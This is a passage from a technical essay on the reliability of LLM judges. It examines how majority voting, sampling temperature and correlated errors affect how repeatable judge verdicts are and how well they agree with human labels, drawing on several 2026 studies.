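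The curve measures how well a few votes recover the judge's own majority verdict. Yagubyan describes the remaining differences as "incorrect outcomes", but the experiment has no human labels for the pairs. If the judge prefers the worse response in 80% of calls, more votes will recover that wrong preference more reliably.

Another problem with the recommended protocol is that Yagubyan uses the curve from temperature 1 to justify a minimum of ten trials at temperature zero. At temperature zero, single verdicts matched the ten-run majority 97.2% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 92.1% for GPT-4.1-mini, so fewer trials should be enough. Yagubyan suggests three to five elsewhere in the paper. A more useful proposal of Yagubyan's is to screen every comparison with five to ten trials, then use 20 to 50 for those that look borderline.

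### When ten matching verdicts are one observation

The derivation assumed that calls are independent, but repeated calls at temperature zero may not be independent. If a judge returns A whenever the server is busy and B whenever it is quiet, ten calls sent in the same second will probably all return the same verdict. Ten matching verdicts from independent calls would be good evidence that the judge returns that verdict at least 74% of the time, but ten calls that share the same batch conditions, or ten copies of one stored answer, give about as much evidence as one call.

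Disabling caching and spreading out the calls help here too. Requesting several outputs in a single call probably makes the problem worse at temperature zero, because the server may process the prompt only once, and every output then starts from the same rounding errors.

Above temperature zero, each call draws its own tokens, so shared conditions matter much less. The votes can still be too alike to help, because a judge that gets a comparison wrong tends to get it wrong every time. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured this with juries made of repeated samples from one judge at a temperature of 0.7. They used pairwise benchmarks with known preferences, including LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs, most of them chosen to mislead judges.

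Their measure is the error correlation, ρ, which is 1 if a judge's repeated votes on a comparison are always all right or all wrong. For Qwen3 judges on LLMBar, ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972, and for MiniMax judges between 0.664 and 0.706. With two possible verdicts and an average accuracy of a, the disagreement rate between two votes is

2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ)

The smallest Qwen3 judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a total gain of about eight comparisons. At its one-vote accuracy, the Qwen3 correlations imply that two votes disagree on only 1.4% to 2.8% of comparisons, even with sampling on, so a majority vote could change few verdicts.

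Yang and colleagues also tested how well theory predicts jury accuracy. The simple formula assumes that a vote is equally likely to be right on every comparison. Its median error was 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on another benchmark, PandaLM. Letting that probability vary between comparisons, following a beta distribution whose spread they set from ρ, reduced the median errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points. A developer can therefore use a small labeled sample with a few repeats to estimate how much voting will improve accuracy, before paying for votes on the whole dataset.

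Using different judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the value of a panel as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄)

where n is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. Their ten open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of comparisons from RewardBench, a set with known preferences, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when the researchers changed the wording, the order of the labels or the temperature.

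For five samples from a judge whose votes have a correlation (ρ) of 0.95, the formula gives about 1.04 effective votes. Hossain and colleagues caution that it measures lost information and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Ignoring the correlation can still make a significance test misleading. In 28% of one set of resampled panels, the difference was significant when every vote was counted separately but not when each comparison was counted once.

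### Voting at temperature zero and at higher temperatures

If the verdict is the judge's first token, voting at a higher temperature uses many samples to reach the verdict that greedy decoding gives in one, since temperature doesn't change which verdict is more likely. Software that can read the logits can also calculate the expected share of votes for A directly from them.

When the judge writes a rationale before its verdict, greedy decoding and majority voting can produce different labels. In the earlier example of a judge that opened its rationale with either pain relief or the emergency warning, greedy decoding always returned A, but the judge chose B in 62.5% of calls at a temperature of 1. A majority vote over eleven samples would return B about 81% of the time. Greedy decoding follows the single most likely path at each step, while voting adds up all the paths that lead to each verdict.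 Voting therefore has an advantage if good reasoning can take many forms, but a disadvantage if sampling makes the rationales worse.

The evidence is mixed. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had judges score four responses to each of 1,753 prompts from 1 to 10. They counted a prompt as correct only if the right response scored higher than the other three. Averaging eight scores per response at a temperature of 1 raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, a gain of 9.8 points. At a temperature of 0, averaging eight scores raised accuracy by only 4.6 points. Most of the improvement came with the first three scores.

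Much of that gain may come from breaking ties, which counted as errors. Whole-number scores from a single call left the top responses tied on 20.4% of prompts, and averaging eight scores cut this to 4.5%. If nothing else changed, breaking about 62% of those ties correctly would account for the whole gain. Repeats at temperature zero are mostly identical, so they break fewer ties. A judge that must choose between two responses has no such ties to break, so it should gain less from voting.

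Other studies found no difference or the opposite effect. In Bohacek and colleagues' study, temperature did not affect how well averaged sycophancy scores ranked the responses. Lee and colleagues got better labels from one greedy rationale than from 16 sampled ones. Sampled votes therefore need to be checked against human labels before a developer adopts them, and a moderate temperature is a safer starting point than 1.

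### Does a fixed verdict agree less with people?

Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that it does. They tested three open-weight judges (Llama 3.1 70B, a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Qwen, and Qwen3 32B) on three kinds of task. On SummaC, the judges marked summaries as consistent or inconsistent with a source document. On SummEval, they rated summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For 761 MT-Bench examples, each with at least two human ratings, they chose between two conversations or declared a tie.

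Each judge ran three times on the researchers' own servers, with the same prompts and a temperature of 0.6. Agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was below the conventional threshold of 0.8 on SummaC and MT-Bench. On SummEval, the DeepSeek and Qwen judges were fairly repeatable for coherence and consistency but not for fluency. Asking the judges to reason step by step, or showing them ten worked examples, changed the SummaC alphas by less than 0.015.

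For SummaC, they also compared three kinds of verdict with human labels: a single sampled run, the majority of the three runs, and a run with sampling turned off. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | One sampled run, SummaC | Majority of three, SummaC | No sampling, SummaC |
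|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.326 | 0.265 | 59.1% ± 2.06 | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.628 | 0.507 | 69.8% ± 0.50 | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 | 0.788 | 0.563 | 79.4% ± 0.32 | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling hurts performance and that repeatability trades off against accuracy. The table only weakly supports this. The fixed verdicts were worse than a single sampled run by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points, and none of these gaps exceeds one standard deviation of the sampled runs. All three gaps have the same sign, but that would happen one time in four if each sign were a coin toss.

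The majority vote has a clearer advantage. It beat the average single run by 1.2 to 2.5 points and the fixed verdict by 1.4 to 3.0 points, and for DeepSeek and Qwen it beat the best of the three runs. Three calls cost three times as much as one, but repeating a call with sampling off would have brought no improvement. The finding is therefore a better argument for voting than against greedy decoding, and it concerns factual yes-or-no labels. The comparison did not include MT-Bench, the only one of the three tasks with preference verdicts.

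### Consistent mistakes

Taking the majority of repeated votes makes the judge's more common verdict on each comparison more likely to be the final one, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a judge chooses the correct response in 80% of calls on 70 comparisons and in only 30% of calls on the other 30. On average, one vote per comparison gets 65 right, the majority of three gets 69, and the majority of eleven gets between 71 and 72. With unlimited votes the total falls to 70, because the judge then gets all 30 harder comparisons wrong.

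Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found a similar plateau when judges decided whether a research report or a coding agent's work met a single written requirement. They tested repeated voting with six judges on a fifth of the benchmark. Voting improved agreement with human labels, more so on coding, but most of the gain came within three to five votes. Peng and colleagues explain that further votes can't correct errors a judge makes consistently. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), taking the majority of three votes raised a judge's correlation with human scores from 0.854 to 0.863, and five or seven votes did no better overall.

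Repeatability limits accuracy, because a single call can't match a fixed answer key more often than it returns the judge's most common verdict. A judge with a mean minority share of 13.6%, the average in Yagubyan's data, can therefore be right at most 86.4% of the time on one call. But repeatability doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly repeatable.

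Haldar and Hockenmaier's more repeatable judges also agreed more often with people. On MT-Bench, Llama matched human verdicts 55.6% of the time, DeepSeek 66.8% and Qwen 71.9%, the same order as their alphas. The judges differ in general ability, which could raise both alpha and accuracy, so this doesn't show that making a given judge steadier would make it more accurate.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found the opposite order in two smaller judges, with the more repeatable one agreeing less with human raters. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times per response. Llama gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of responses and Qwen on 92.3%. Llama's scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters, and Qwen's had a correlation of only 0.340. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on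 average. The human raters agreed closely with one another, so noisy human labels are an unlikely explanation. The data show that a judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still judge poorly, but not that Qwen was the better judge, because the confidence intervals for the two correlations overlap.

### The case for a deterministic judge

Repeatable verdicts are useful even when they are no more accurate. Someone who disputes a stored label can rerun the judge to check that the recorded inputs produced it. A developer who edits a prompt can attribute any changed verdict to the edit, without having to subtract rerun variation as Yorke did. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) sets the temperature to zero for most of its tests "to achieve as much repeatability as possible".

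Making a judge deterministic doesn't make its close verdicts less arbitrary. On a near-tie, a trivial edit such as an extra space could still change the winner, and the new winner would be the same on every run. A developer debugging a prompt would know that the edit caused the change, but not whether it made the judge better.

Verdicts can also be audited without greedy decoding. A deterministic server that accepts a seed for each request, like the SGLang mode described earlier, can reproduce eleven sampled votes exactly, though it serves requests more slowly. If the service is not deterministic, the developer can store the full text of every vote. An auditor can't regenerate those votes but can see the split behind a label and the reasons given on each side, which a single repeatable verdict would not show.

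In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate a verdict for up to three rounds, and some pairs' accuracy rose by around 30 percentage points. They could not tell how much of the change came from the debate, because the software counted an unreadable first answer as a vote for A and kept the previous verdict when it could not read a later one. It also saved neither the raw outputs nor a record of which answers it had failed to read. In a majority vote, the same default would add a vote for A whenever the judge's output was unreadable, making the resulting label look more repeatable than the judge is.
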